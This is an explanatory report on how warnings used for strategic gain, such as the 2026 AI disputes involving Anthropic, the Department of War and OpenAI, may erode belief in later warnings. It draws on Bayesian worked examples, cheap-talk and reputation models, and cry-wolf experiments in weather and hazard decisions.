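# Safety alarms used as leverage and the credibility of later AI warnings

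## What it means to use a safety alarm as leverage

People usually issue warnings to protect others from a danger, but a warning can also win its sender something else, such as a contract term, a favourable law, votes or customers. In 2026, two disputes over artificial intelligence raised the suspicion that warnings were being used this way. One was over whether the US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) called Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, a national security risk to win a contract dispute. The other was over whether Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI warned of catastrophe to get rules that favoured them.

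If the answer to either question is yes, or if enough people think it is, people and governments may be slower to believe and act on a later, real warning about AI. The worry goes back to Aesop's fable of the shepherd boy, who lied about a wolf for fun until nobody came. Researchers use *cry-wolf effect* more broadly, for any fall in belief in warnings, or response to them, caused by earlier false alarms. Many of the false alarms they study were honest mistakes by weather services, so applying their results to a warner under suspicion takes some care with terms.

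### Kinds of alarm

An *instrumental alarm* is a warning that someone issues, times, words or withholds to gain something other than protection from the danger. The definition depends only on the purpose, so the danger may be real or imaginary. A company that found a serious flaw in its model and kept quiet until it had sold its shares would also qualify.

A *pretext* is a stated safety or security reason that is not the actual reason for an action. For example, an official uses a pretext when they ban a supplier to punish it but cite security as the reason.

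Several other things can be mistaken for using a safety alarm as leverage. One is a *good-faith false alarm*, in which the warner is sincere but no harmful event follows. On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly sent an alert about an incoming missile to phones across the state. Mackie's *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note for University College London's Warning Research Centre, cites a study that found lingering symptoms of traumatic stress among people who experienced the false alarm.

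An *averted emergency* is a real danger that a warning helped to prevent, so the warning later looks like a false alarm. Anthropic's warning about its Mythos model may turn out to be an example. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), Anthropic announced in April 2026 that the new model could find and exploit undiscovered software flaws. It at first gave the model only to a fixed group of critical infrastructure companies so that they could repair their own systems. If those companies escape serious attack, outsiders will have trouble telling whether the repairs worked or Anthropic had overstated the danger.

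*Exaggeration* is harder to classify, because it can be meant to protect people. A forecaster might privately put the chance of a flood at 30% but announce that it is nearly certain. This exaggeration is an instrumental alarm if the forecaster is trying to get a bigger budget, but not if the aim is to get people to leave their homes.

An *unresolved warning* has no date or test that could show it right or wrong. In May 2023, AI executives and scientists signed a statement that named extinction from AI as a risk but gave no date. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the campaign Pull the Plug, lists the industry's talk of extinction among past alarms and says that none of them has come to pass. That is true, but Jones counts the extinction warning as a failed one, and an undated warning about the future cannot have failed yet.

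Much of the later argument depends on distinguishing error, exaggeration and pretext. Someone who warns in error is wrong about the facts. Someone who exaggerates overstates the strength of the evidence. Someone who uses a pretext misstates their reason for acting, though they may have every fact about the danger right.

### Real dangers and suspected motives

A warning can therefore be true and also be used as leverage. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, treats the hacking abilities of Mythos as real. It also observes that the government's new interest in controlling such models came soon after a public clash over the military's use of Claude, and calls it understandable that people worried officials might also use model reviews and export controls to discipline companies they saw as noncompliant. Proof that the danger is real would not settle that worry, and a warning is not shown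 to be false just because a company profits from it.

A warning can also have mixed motives. An executive may sincerely fear an accident and still time the warning for the month before a share sale. The natural test is whether the same person would have given the same warning, at the same time and in the same words, with nothing to gain. Nobody can run that test directly, so judges, reporters and rivals infer motive from what they can see.

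One sign that a safety alarm is being used as leverage is conduct that does not fit the stated fear. In the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. Lin noted that the Secretary of War had proposed treating the company as essential to national security days before the department labelled it a risk, and that the department was still pursuing a contract with it immediately afterwards. She found none of this "consistent with a genuine fear" of sabotage. A month later, in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of three appeal judges, applying a different statute, found "ample support" for the security concern. They agreed that the exclusion followed from a refused contract term. But they considered the dispute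 over the contract's limits part of the risk, because it left the department unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. On that reading, the department had no separate, hidden reason. The question was still open in late November, when Morse (2026) judged in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case.

Observers have mostly inferred the companies' motives from what the companies could gain. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, pointed to the coming US midterm elections and to the money the companies and their investors stood to make from stock market listings. Possible gain alone is weak evidence, since nearly everyone who issues a warning gets attention or funds from it. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) identifies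 three suspicions: that the companies are advertising how powerful their products are, distracting from present harms, or seeking *regulatory capture*, meaning rules that serve the regulated firms. Alexander calls all three clearly false, partly because Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was already discussing the danger in 2013, when he had no job in the technology industry. That date is good evidence that Amodei believed in the danger before he stood to make money from it, but much weaker evidence about the timing and wording of warnings, which a sincere believer can still choose for advantage.

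### Belief, trust and action

*Credibility* here means how much a warning raises its hearer's belief in the danger. It differs from trust in the source, and both differ from protective action, such as leaving a flood plain, repairing software or passing a law.

Trust depends on at least honesty and competence, and a source can be honest without being competent. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, the political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026) accepts that the insiders who warn of extinction mean what they say, but adds that their belief gives no one else a reason to agree. He does not accuse them of bad faith, yet the warning still loses its credibility.

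People can also act on a warning without believing it. Mackie reports that as Hurricane Sandy approached the United States in October 2012, the National Weather Service urged residents who thought the storm "over-hyped and exaggerated" to err on the side of caution. Similarly, a federal agency, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluates some of the companies' models even though President Trump has dismissed talk of AI's risks to humanity as a hoax, according to ABC News.

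Two measures describe how often a warning system goes wrong. The *false alarm ratio* is the share of warnings that are not followed by the event. If a weather service issues 20 tornado warnings in a year and tornadoes follow 6 of them, the ratio is 14 out of 20, or 0.7. A *missed event* is one that strikes without a warning. If 8 tornadoes touched down that year, the service missed 2. The service could lower the ratio by warning only when it was nearly sure, but it would then miss more tornadoes.

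A forecaster with good judgement can still have a high ratio. If a forecaster warns whenever the chance of disaster reaches 10%, and always estimates that chance correctly, nine out of ten warnings will come to nothing. By Jones's account, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within about ten years at 10%. Even if that estimate were perfect, the most likely outcome would be that this doesn't happen. Mackie compares such warnings to fire insurance, which nobody considers a mistake because the house did not burn.

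The false alarm ratio does not account for motive. A lie and an honest mistake raise it equally, and an alarm used as leverage counts as a success if the danger arrives. Studies that relate the ratio to public response therefore cannot show how people respond when they think a warner was using them.

### The causal claim in four links

The claim that using a safety alarm as leverage makes people believe later warnings less describes a chain of four links. People come to see the alarm as a means to another end (the motive link), so they trust its source less (the trust link). They then believe the next warning less (the belief link) and do less to protect themselves or others (the action link). Any of the first three links could hold while the next one fails.

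Evidence for the motive link would show that people who hear the alarm attribute it to self-interest. A survey could ask people why they think a company gave its warning, or an experiment could tell half the participants what the sender stood to gain. If people who knew about the stake still thought the sender was sincere, the chain would fail at its first link. Hostile commentary, such as Jones's description of the predictions as "self-promotion masquerading as self-criticism", is weak evidence because it shows that some people draw the inference, but not how many.

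To show that suspected motives reduce trust, researchers would have to follow the same people over time and find that their trust fell after they came to suspect a motive, and fell further than it does after an honest mistake. An explanation can repair the damage from an honest mistake. Mackie writes that when the public understands why a false alarm happened, its response to another warning usually does not decrease. Learning that the warner wanted a contract would hardly reassure anyone. If trust held steady, or fell no further than after an error, it would be doubtful that leverage does extra harm. A single poll after the alarm could not distinguish people put off by it from those who already disliked AI companies and would find a selfish motive in whatever the companies said.

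Testing the belief link requires a second warning. In the cleanest design, two groups that differ only in how they viewed an earlier alarm would hear the same new warning, and researchers would measure how much each group's estimate of the danger changed. Equal changes would count against the link. The changes might well be equal if people can turn to other sources. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. A reader who distrusts every AI company could still believe a warning because of that survey. But suspicion could also spread from the companies to academics who have nothing to sell, which would do more damage than a loss of trust in one source.

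Only records of behaviour can test the action link. For hurricanes that behaviour is evacuation, and for AI it is mostly what governments and companies do, such as passing laws, testing models or delaying a release. If belief fell but behaviour stayed the same, that would refute the link. Less action after a false alarm does not confirm the whole chain, because people have other reasons to stop responding. As Mackie notes, people who act on a warning that comes to nothing can feel foolish and think their preparations wasted. This can happen whatever the warner's motive was.

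### Why AI emergencies are a hard case

A weather service issues many warnings, and residents usually learn within a day whether each one was right. Nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe of the kind the companies describe, so there is no series of past cases from which to calculate a false alarm ratio. Anyone who loses credibility when warning about AI may get few chances to regain it before they have to warn of a real catastrophe.

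Whoever raises a safety alarm also tends to hold the evidence for it. A *frontier AI company*, one that trains the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, sees how a new model behaves before almost anyone outside does. Governments also keep their security assessments private. In the Pentagon dispute, the official record came out only through a lawsuit, and the federal court for the Northern District of California found that a four-page memorandum contained the government's entire rationale. A company that publishes an alarming essay does not face a similar demand for its files.

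Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for the industry to slow down. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, reported on 2 December that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all pleaded for strict limits on the same day. Even this agreement among competitors could be either a sincere offer to give up an advantage or an attempt by market leaders to get rules that newcomers could not afford to meet.

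Economists call a message *cheap talk* if the sender loses nothing by sending it and nobody can check it when it arrives. A *costly signal* is a message or act that requires too large a sacrifice for a sender who did not believe it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about extinction. By Alexander's account, he probably gave up millions of dollars in shares, which looks like a costly signal. But such a signal persuades only people who believe the sacrifice was real, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

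Outside testers can narrow the gap between what a company knows and what everyone else can check. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. President Biden created its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in 2023, and companies submit models to it voluntarily. METR, an independent nonprofit, measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own and reviews companies' claims about risk. None of the three sells AI models, but they generally need a company's cooperation to examine its unreleased models.

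## Theory: why a suspected motive costs more than an honest mistake

Someone who hears a warning has to judge the danger and the source at the same time. Probability theory gives a rule for doing both, and game theory describes how a source would behave if it knew that listeners followed the rule. The analysis here assumes that the listener already has some suspicion of the source's motive, and shows how far trust, belief and action should then fall. How real people react is a question for experiments.

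### A worked example

Suppose the chance of an emergency in any period, such as a year, is 5% (the *base rate*). The listener thinks the source of a warning is either honest or strategic. An honest source warns in 90% of emergencies and, by mistake, in 10% of quiet periods. A strategic source warns when it has something to gain, which is 60% of the time whether or not there is an emergency. At the start, the listener thinks there is a 20% chance that the source is strategic.

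The listener updates by Bayes' rule, which weighs each possible explanation of a warning by how often it would produce one. In an emergency, the chance of hearing a warning is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84. In a quiet period, it is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20. The chance of both an emergency and a warning is 0.05 × 0.84 = 0.042, and the chance of both a quiet period and a warning is 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19. The total chance of a warning is 0.232, and emergencies account for 0.042 of it, so the first warning raises the listener's belief in an emergency from 5% to about 18%.

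If the danger does not appear after the first warning, the listener has more reason to suspect the source. A strategic source gives a false alarm in 60% of quiet periods and an honest one in 10%, so the chance that the source is strategic rises from 20% to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.08) = 60%, where 0.12 is 0.2 × 0.6 and 0.08 is 0.8 × 0.1. Repeating the first calculation with 60% in place of 20% gives a belief of about 9% that the danger is real after a second warning. If that warning is also false, the belief after a third is about 6%, hardly more than it would be without a warning.

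| Warning | Chance that the source is strategic, before the warning | Belief in an emergency, after the warning | The same belief if the source is known to be honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 18% | 32% |
| Second, after one false alarm | 60% | 9% | 32% |
| Third, after two | 90% | 6% | 32% |
| Fourth, after three | 98% | 5% | 32% |

The last column never changes. If the listener knows that the source is honest, the chance of a real warning is 0.045 and the chance of a mistaken one is 0.095, so 32% of warnings are real. The listener already expects about two in three warnings to be false alarms, so another false alarm doesn't lower their trust in the next warning.

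Trust can recover after a false alarm, but slowly. The odds that the source is strategic start at 1 to 4, and each false alarm multiplies them by six (60% divided by 10%). A correct warning multiplies them by only two thirds (60% divided by 90%), so it takes four or five correct warnings to undo one false alarm, and emergencies are rare. The source can regain trust faster by staying silent when there is no emergency, because each quiet period in which it does so multiplies the odds by four ninths. One such period after the first false alarm would raise belief in the next warning from 9% to 12%.

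An honest source with a broken detector that went off at random 60% of the time would produce the same figures, because the arithmetic doesn't depend on motive. So the example shows that suspicion lowers credibility more than mistakes the listener has already allowed for do, but not that bad motives lower it more than incompetence does.

There are other reasons to think a suspected motive damages credibility more than an honest mistake. An explanation can excuse a mistake more easily than a selfish motive, and a listener can discover a motive without any false alarm. If a leaked email raised the chance that the source was strategic from 20% to 60%, the listener would put the chance of real danger at 9% after the next warning, even if every earlier warning had been right. *How online misinformation works* (2025), a paper on how communication can damage reputations, cites evidence that people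 judge lies and honest mistakes differently. It adds that gossip spreads reputations quickly, so a source can lose the trust of people who never heard the original alarm.

### When a warning is worth acting on

When people believe a warning less, their behaviour changes only if the chance of harm they perceive falls below the level that makes protection worthwhile. That level is usually set by the *cost-loss rule*, under which protection is worthwhile when the chance of harm exceeds the cost of protection divided by the loss it avoids. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, used this rule as the benchmark for a game in which players could pay a fixed cost to avoid the risk of losing 100 tokens. When safety cost 25 tokens, players did best on average by paying whenever the chance of a loss was above 25%.

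Protection is often only partial. Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi (2019), in *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation*, allow for this by giving people some chance of harm even if they leave the building. If leaving only halves the danger, the loss avoided is half as large and the threshold doubles.

A flood barrier that costs £10,000 to put up and prevents £100,000 of damage is worth putting up when the chance of a flood is above 10%. In the worked example, the listener puts the chance at 18% after the first warning and puts up the barrier. That warning proves false, so after the second the listener puts the chance at only 9% and leaves the barrier down. A listener who knew the source was honest would put it up every time.

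With a different threshold, losing belief in the warnings may not change what someone does. Someone with a threshold of 5.5% would still act on the third warning, although by then they would hardly believe it. Someone with a threshold of 3% would keep the barrier up permanently, since the base rate alone justifies it. False alarms therefore do the most harm to action when protection is too expensive to keep up all the time but worth using when a warning is reliable, as with evacuating a city or halting a large research project.

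A source and its listeners can also differ in good faith over how likely a danger must be to justify an alarm. A reader's comment on *How much should the ideal person cry wolf*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, imagines a shepherd for whom a wolf is a hundred times worse than a false alarm, while for the neighbours it is only ten times worse. The shepherd has good reason to give a twentieth false alarm even though the neighbours have good reason to stop coming.

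Rigos and colleagues find the same problem in their model. If an authority cares enough about casualties and loses little by ordering an evacuation, it will give the order even when its detector shows no threat. The order then contains no information, and people rely on the base rate. Better detection can prevent this. Increasing what the authority loses by ordering an evacuation can too, because it will then give the order only when the readings are alarming. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, reach a related conclusion about weather forecasts. When the public's compliance depends on how many false alarms it has seen, the best threshold for issuing a warning is no longer simply the cost-loss ratio.

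### How a source with something to gain behaves

The strategic source in the example warns at a fixed rate, but a real one would choose its warnings with the listener's reaction in mind. The standard starting point is the model in Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), where a well-informed sender reports to a listener, who then makes a decision that affects them both. The report is cheap talk, and the two want somewhat different decisions.

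In a simple example, the danger lies anywhere from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely. The listener wants to match the level of protection to the danger, and the sender always wants 10 points more protection. If the listener believed the reports, the sender would add 10 to each of them. A listener who expected this would subtract 10, so the sender would add 20, and so on. Because this never settles, the sender can't credibly report the exact level of danger.

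Two vague messages can be credible. Suppose the sender says "low" when the danger is below 30 and "high" when it is above. The listener responds with the average of each range, 15 or 65. A sender who sees a danger of exactly 30 wants protection of 40, which is 25 points from both responses, so the sender gains nothing by switching messages. Below 30 the sender prefers the response to "low", and above 30 the response to "high". Both messages are therefore true, but "high" covers everything from a moderate danger to a catastrophe.

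The closer the two sides' interests are, the more precise the messages can be. If the sender wants at least 25 points more than the listener, the listener learns nothing, an outcome that game theorists call *babbling*. Even a modest, well-known bias therefore limits what a warner can credibly communicate. An agency known to be a little too cautious can still persuade people that a danger is high, but it cannot convince them that this time it is much worse than usual.

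In that model the listener knows what the sender wants. In Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), the listener is unsure, and the two interact repeatedly. A sender with hostile aims then has a reason to be accurate for a while, because each good report makes the listener more willing to rely on the next one. Eventually the sender can gain more from a deception than it would lose by never being trusted again. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) describe this as the typical pattern in such models, with the sender building trust and then destroying it by exploiting it. A good record is therefore weaker evidence of honesty when the stakes suddenly rise, or when the source is about to leave and has no future credibility to protect.

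Sobel's deceiver gets caught, but Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, showed that financial insiders and investment gurus can manipulate prices repeatedly without the public ever fully finding them out. These sources' private information is sometimes wrong, so when an announcement fails, the public can't tell whether it was a lie or bad luck. In the worked example, suppose the strategic source imitates the honest one in emergencies but warns in 20% of quiet periods instead of 60%. A false alarm then raises the chance that the source is strategic from 20% to only 33%. The source still gives twice as many false alarms as an honest one, but the listener will take much longer to notice.

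While these models are about dishonest sources, Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, examines how suspicion affects an honest one. In his model, a public official is deciding on a policy that would benefit a special interest. An expert who shares the official's goals has some information about whether the policy is needed, but the official suspects that the expert might be working for the special interest and so would favour the policy regardless. After the decision, everyone sees whether the policy was needed.

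The same logic applies to warnings if "the policy is needed" means "the danger is real". A biased expert warns more often than an honest one, so any warning, even one that proves right, makes the expert look more biased. Suppose that experts read the danger correctly three times out of four, that the official is 80% sure the expert is honest, and that a biased expert would always warn. By Morris's formulas, the official's confidence in an honest expert falls to 75% after a correct warning and to 50% after a wrong one. It rises to 100% if the expert says there is no danger, even if that is wrong.

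The honest expert now has a reason to keep quiet about a real danger, because the expert wants the official to listen next time, when the question may be more important. Morris proves that if the later decision matters enough compared with the present one, the official learns nothing from the expert's advice on the present one, even though both of them wanted the official to be informed.

Morris also finds benefits in suspicion. It restrains biased experts, who sometimes tell the truth to protect their reputations, and it helps officials learn whether an expert is biased. The harm depends on the official suspecting bias in one direction. If the official thought the expert was equally likely to be an alarmist or an apologist, an honest expert could speak freely in the simple version of the model. The harm also arises only with judgements that nobody can verify, because an expert who could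 later prove what they had seen would have no reason to hide it.

There is some sign of this silence outside the models. In *Crying wolf*, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024) found across ten studies that people hesitate to warn of unlikely but large risks because they expect blame if nothing happens. These people fear looking alarmist, though, whereas Morris's expert fears looking bought.

Public agencies face a similar choice. In *Warning Against Recurring Risks*, Alizamir, de Véricourt and Wang (2020) modelled an agency based on the World Health Organization, which wants governments to respond to both the current threat and the next one. The agency's reputation is how accurate others think its information is. An agency with a low reputation sometimes plays a threat down, one with a high reputation sometimes exaggerates, and only one in between reports everything it knows. So a source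 that only wants to protect people may still misreport a danger, and an outsider who catches it exaggerating can't safely infer a selfish motive.

### Whether expected false alarms prove anything

An obvious objection is that even forecasters with perfect judgement give many false alarms, so people shouldn't lose trust in a source for giving them. *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this point with a story about a boy who shouts that there is a 5% chance of a wolf. The villagers find none and call him an alarmist. When he shouts a third time, nobody comes, but there is a wolf and it eats the villagers.

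A few false alarms are weak evidence against the boy who cried wolf. If each warning has a 5% chance of being right, he will raise an average of nineteen false alarms before the first wolf comes, and his first ten warnings will all be false about 60% of the time. Each false alarm shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.05 towards a rival who says there is no chance of a wolf, so it would take about fourteen to double them. *How much should the ideal person cry wolf* applies the same reasoning to people who worry about AI. If a disaster is a hundred times worse than a false alarm, it is worth accepting as many as ninety-nine false alarms to prevent one disaster.

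That holds for a boy whose honesty and judgement the villagers already know, as in the last column of the table. Otherwise it leaves out most of the evidence in a false alarm. In the worked example, a false alarm multiplies the odds that the source is strategic by six. Most of that increase comes from the warning itself, because an honest source would probably have kept quiet. A strategic source warns in 60% of all periods and an honest one in 14%, so a warning multiplies the odds by 4.3. The objection is right that the alarm's failure proves little, since nothing happens after 95% of a strategic source's warnings and 68% of an honest one's, which multiplies the odds by only 1.4.

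So the objection works when listeners have good reason to expect an honest source to warn often. A warner can give them that reason by stating the probability, or by announcing in advance how likely a danger must be to trigger a warning. The objection doesn't work for someone who shouts "wolf" and explains afterwards that they meant 5%. It also doesn't help someone who said 95%, because a quiet night is nineteen times as likely if the true chance of a wolf was 5% as if it was 95%. A reader commenting on the *Parable* makes a similar distinction. Villagers who panic have misunderstood the boy if he says every day that a wolf might come that evening. But if he announces that a wolf is in the village whenever he thinks this at least 5% likely, they will learn to ignore him as people ignore car alarms.

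Stating a probability also has drawbacks. *How online misinformation works* notes that hedged statements affect a speaker's reputation less but also persuade less. Someone who only ever says "5%" is also never clearly wrong. *How much should the ideal person cry wolf* acknowledges that this would excuse any number of alarms, and recommends scoring people's predictions over a long record. That would work for a weather forecaster, but someone who warns only of catastrophes may never have enough results to score, although they could also make predictions about smaller, earlier events that their view implies.

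### Unresolved warnings and averted emergencies

The example suggests that leaving a warning undated does little to protect the source's credibility, even though nobody can show that the warning failed. Just knowing that the source issued it raises the listener's estimate of the chance that the source is strategic from 20% to 52%. After a new warning in the next period, the listener's belief is then 9.9%, just below the 10% threshold for the flood barrier. The chance that the source is strategic would have risen to 60% if the first warning had failed outright, and fallen to 14% if the emergency had arrived. By leaving out the date, the source avoids a small extra loss of credibility but gives up the chance to be proved right.

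The calculation assumes that a strategic source warns more often than an honest one. If listeners expect an honest source with the same information to warn constantly, another warning should not make them more suspicious. It also assumes that each warning is new. A source that repeats a single undated prediction for ten years has given one warning, which should not be counted as ten false alarms.

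Listeners can also mistake an averted emergency for a false alarm. When precautions may have worked without leaving a trace, a careful listener would learn nothing from the absence of an emergency and would keep the chance that the source is strategic at 52%. A careless listener would count a false alarm and raise that chance to 60%. But if the source can show that the danger was real, for example by producing the explosives that police seized, the warning counts as correct. The chance that the source is strategic then falls to 14%, and the listener's belief in the danger after the next warning is 21% instead of 9%.

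Bakshi and Pinker (2018) write in *Public Warnings in Counterterrorism Operations* that public warnings can be "a victim of their own success". A terrorist may put off an attack because the public is alert, and the public may then take the warning for a false alarm. An adversary could also delay deliberately to wear down an expert's credibility, as the attacker can in Kolb and Conitzer's model in *Crying about a strategic wolf* (2020). But they found that this can help the defenders, because an expert who expects such delays is less tempted to exaggerate and uses credibility more carefully.

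Most of these models assume that listeners find out what happened whether or not they act. This assumption is common, as *The Confidence Game* (2026), a paper on people who delegate tasks to AI agents, points out, but it can easily fail. If a company warns of a hidden software flaw and the customer never looks for it, the customer won't discover that the company was right. A source that people have begun to ignore may then be unable to regain their trust, however accurate it becomes.

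### When a costly signal restores belief

A source can regain credibility by sending a costly signal. Suppose that after one false alarm, the listener thinks there is a 60% chance that the source is strategic, and the source makes a large sacrifice when it issues the next warning. If an honest source would always make the sacrifice and a strategic one never would, the listener's belief that there is an emergency rises from 9% to 32%, as if the false alarm had never happened. If a strategic source would make the sacrifice one time in ten, belief rises to 22%. If a strategic source would make it every time, belief stays at 9%.

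The sacrifice must therefore be larger than what a strategic source would gain from the alarm, but no larger than what an honest source would pay to prevent the harm. Giving up £1 million proves little if the alarm could win a £5 million contract. Giving up £6 million would be strong evidence of sincerity, but an honest source might not have that much. Sincerity becomes more expensive to prove as the possible gain grows. A small charity may find it easier to prove than a rich company because it has less to gain.

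The cost can take several forms. The purest is what economists call *burned money*, which the sender destroys. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik, 2005) builds on a result by the political economists David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks that the option to burn money can expand what a sender can communicate in Crawford and Sobel's model. But burning money is wasteful, and honest senders have to burn it too.

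A penalty that falls only on liars burdens honest warners less. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a range from cheap talk, where lying carries no penalty, to verifiable disclosure, where senders can withhold information but cannot lie. Audits and legal liability move a warning towards verifiable disclosure, and an honest warner loses little by accepting them.

A sender can also accept a penalty that depends on what it does later. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adapts a signalling game by the political scientist James Fearon to two states competing over powerful AI. One state expects to gain a decisive advantage and wants to convince its rival that it won't abuse that advantage, since the rival might otherwise attack first. The state expecting the advantage chooses how strong a signal to send, and that choice affects how much it gains if it later exploits its position.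 Similarly, a company that warns of a danger could bind itself to give up any contract it wins as a result.

Costly signals also reverse the problem that Morris found, in which an honest expert limited to cheap talk is more likely to stay silent the more they care about their reputation. When the expert can signal honesty through a sacrifice, caring more about reputation makes them more willing to make it, and honest and biased experts become easier to tell apart.

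In the example, even a perfect signal of sincerity can't raise belief in a warning above 32%, because an honest source still gives false alarms in 10% of quiet periods. If better detection cut that rate to 2%, the same warning would raise belief to 70%.

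## Laboratory experiments on false alarms and deception

In most experiments on the cry-wolf effect, the warnings come from a machine, so participants have no reason to suspect a motive, unlike the listener in the worked example. But they have to learn from experience how often the machine is wrong. The results show how much errors alone can reduce people's response to warnings. A smaller set of experiments, on trust after deception, comes closer to measuring the effect of a suspected motive.

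### False alarms from a source with no motive

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described the founding experiments in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He threatened participants with a painful shock and then cancelled it. According to the science magazine Nautilus, he found that every false alarm made the warnings seem less trustworthy. In some versions, the warning came in three stages over about three minutes, and participants could protect themselves at any time before the shock. Most of those who protected themselves did so as soon as the first stage began. If people outside the laboratory also decide this early, they may dismiss a discredited source before it can present its evidence.

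Breznitz also measured fear, which is harder to fake than a questionnaire answer but is not the same as belief. In Hess and Breznitz's *Termination of a stressful task reduces fear of an approaching shock*, 96 people waited six minutes for a shock they could not avoid. Half also had to do another stressful task, which ended 30 seconds before the shock was due. Once it ended, their heart rates indicated less fear than the other participants' did, although the shock was just as certain. So a drop in fear after a false alarm doesn't prove that people think the danger is less likely.

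LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, measured decisions instead. Students played the manager of a road maintenance company. They saw a temperature forecast for each of 60 winter nights and chose whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000 in play money, and failing to salt on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile when the chance of freezing was at least 20%. A computer advised most participants to salt when the chance of freezing reached 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on their group. The table gives the results from LeClerc (2014), *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, a dissertation that covers the experiment in more detail and analyses 354 participants.

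| Chance of freezing that triggered the advice to salt | Nights with that advice, out of 60 | False alarms | Freezing nights missed, out of 18 | Trust, from 1 to 6 | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

The compliance score compares participants' decisions with those of people who saw the same forecasts without advice. A score of 1.00 means the advice made no difference.

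The cry-wolf effect appears at the top of the table. With 68% false alarms instead of 64%, trust was about a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals differ) lower, and compliance about half of one. Participants probably did not notice the difference of four percentage points. But a computer that recommends salt on 56 nights out of 60 gives almost no information about which nights are dangerous, so participants had good reason to ignore it, as with the automatic evacuation orders in Rigos and colleagues' model.

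Participants trusted the adviser most cautious about issuing warnings (bottom of the table) at least as much as any other, even though it missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights. However, its advice had no effect on what they did. A source that avoids false alarms by keeping quiet about moderate risks could therefore be well trusted but have little influence. Among participants who saw only the advice, a smaller cut in the false-alarm ratio, from 64% to 60%, made no significant difference to trust, compliance or decision quality.

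In that experiment, fewer false alarms always meant more missed events. *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2024) varied false alarms and missed events separately. The participants, 2,000 UK residents recruited online, played ten "seasons". In each season they had 500 points, which they would lose if extreme weather occurred, and stated the most they would spend on full protection. The forecast gave the chance of extreme weather and included a warning if that chance was 60% or more.

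One group saw accurate forecasts and had false alarms in 13% of its seasons. Another saw forecasts that usually exaggerated low risks, for example by presenting a 15% chance as 60%, and had false alarms in 48% of its seasons. In the tenth season, everyone saw an accurate forecast. When it carried a warning, the first group offered 330 points on average and the second offered 305, a small difference of 0.2 standard deviations. A risk-neutral person would lower their offer by that much if they put the chance of extreme weather at 61% instead of 66%.

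False alarms in the first three seasons of the game lowered the final offer about as much as those in seasons seven to nine, although Hembach-Stunden and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance. Missed events had the opposite effect. A group whose forecasts often understated the danger offered more for protection than the group with accurate forecasts, despite trusting the forecasts less. This held whether or not the last forecast carried a warning.

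People may also respond less often without feeling misled. In 1995, the psychologists James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton described responses to alarms of varying reliability as *probability matching*, in which people respond to roughly 40% of alarms if 40% are real. Under the cost-loss rule, they should respond either to all of them or to none. Someone who matches will respond less often as the share of false alarms rises, even while believing that the alarm is as good as its makers said. A drop in response is therefore weak evidence that the public has lost trust in a source.

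### Whether stating a probability helps

Adding a probability to a warning helped more in these experiments than removing some of the false alarms. Some of LeClerc and Joslyn's participants saw the chance of freezing along with the computer's advice. With the 20% threshold, seeing the probability raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and reduced the average expected cost of a night's decision from about $1,050 to $991. Following the advice every time would have cost $920. Trust rose from 2.42 to 2.83, but the increase fell just short of statistical significance.

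Bolton and Katok compared the formats more directly. In their main study, 240 students each played 100 rounds of a game in which they could pay to avoid the risk of losing 100 tokens. Some students received a flat recommendation, some the probability of a loss, some both and some neither. When protection cost 75 tokens, most students without a forecast took the risk, so following a warning meant changing their usual choice. In rounds where paying was the better choice, students paid 22% of the time with no forecast, 62% with only a recommendation, 88% with only the probability and 82% with both.

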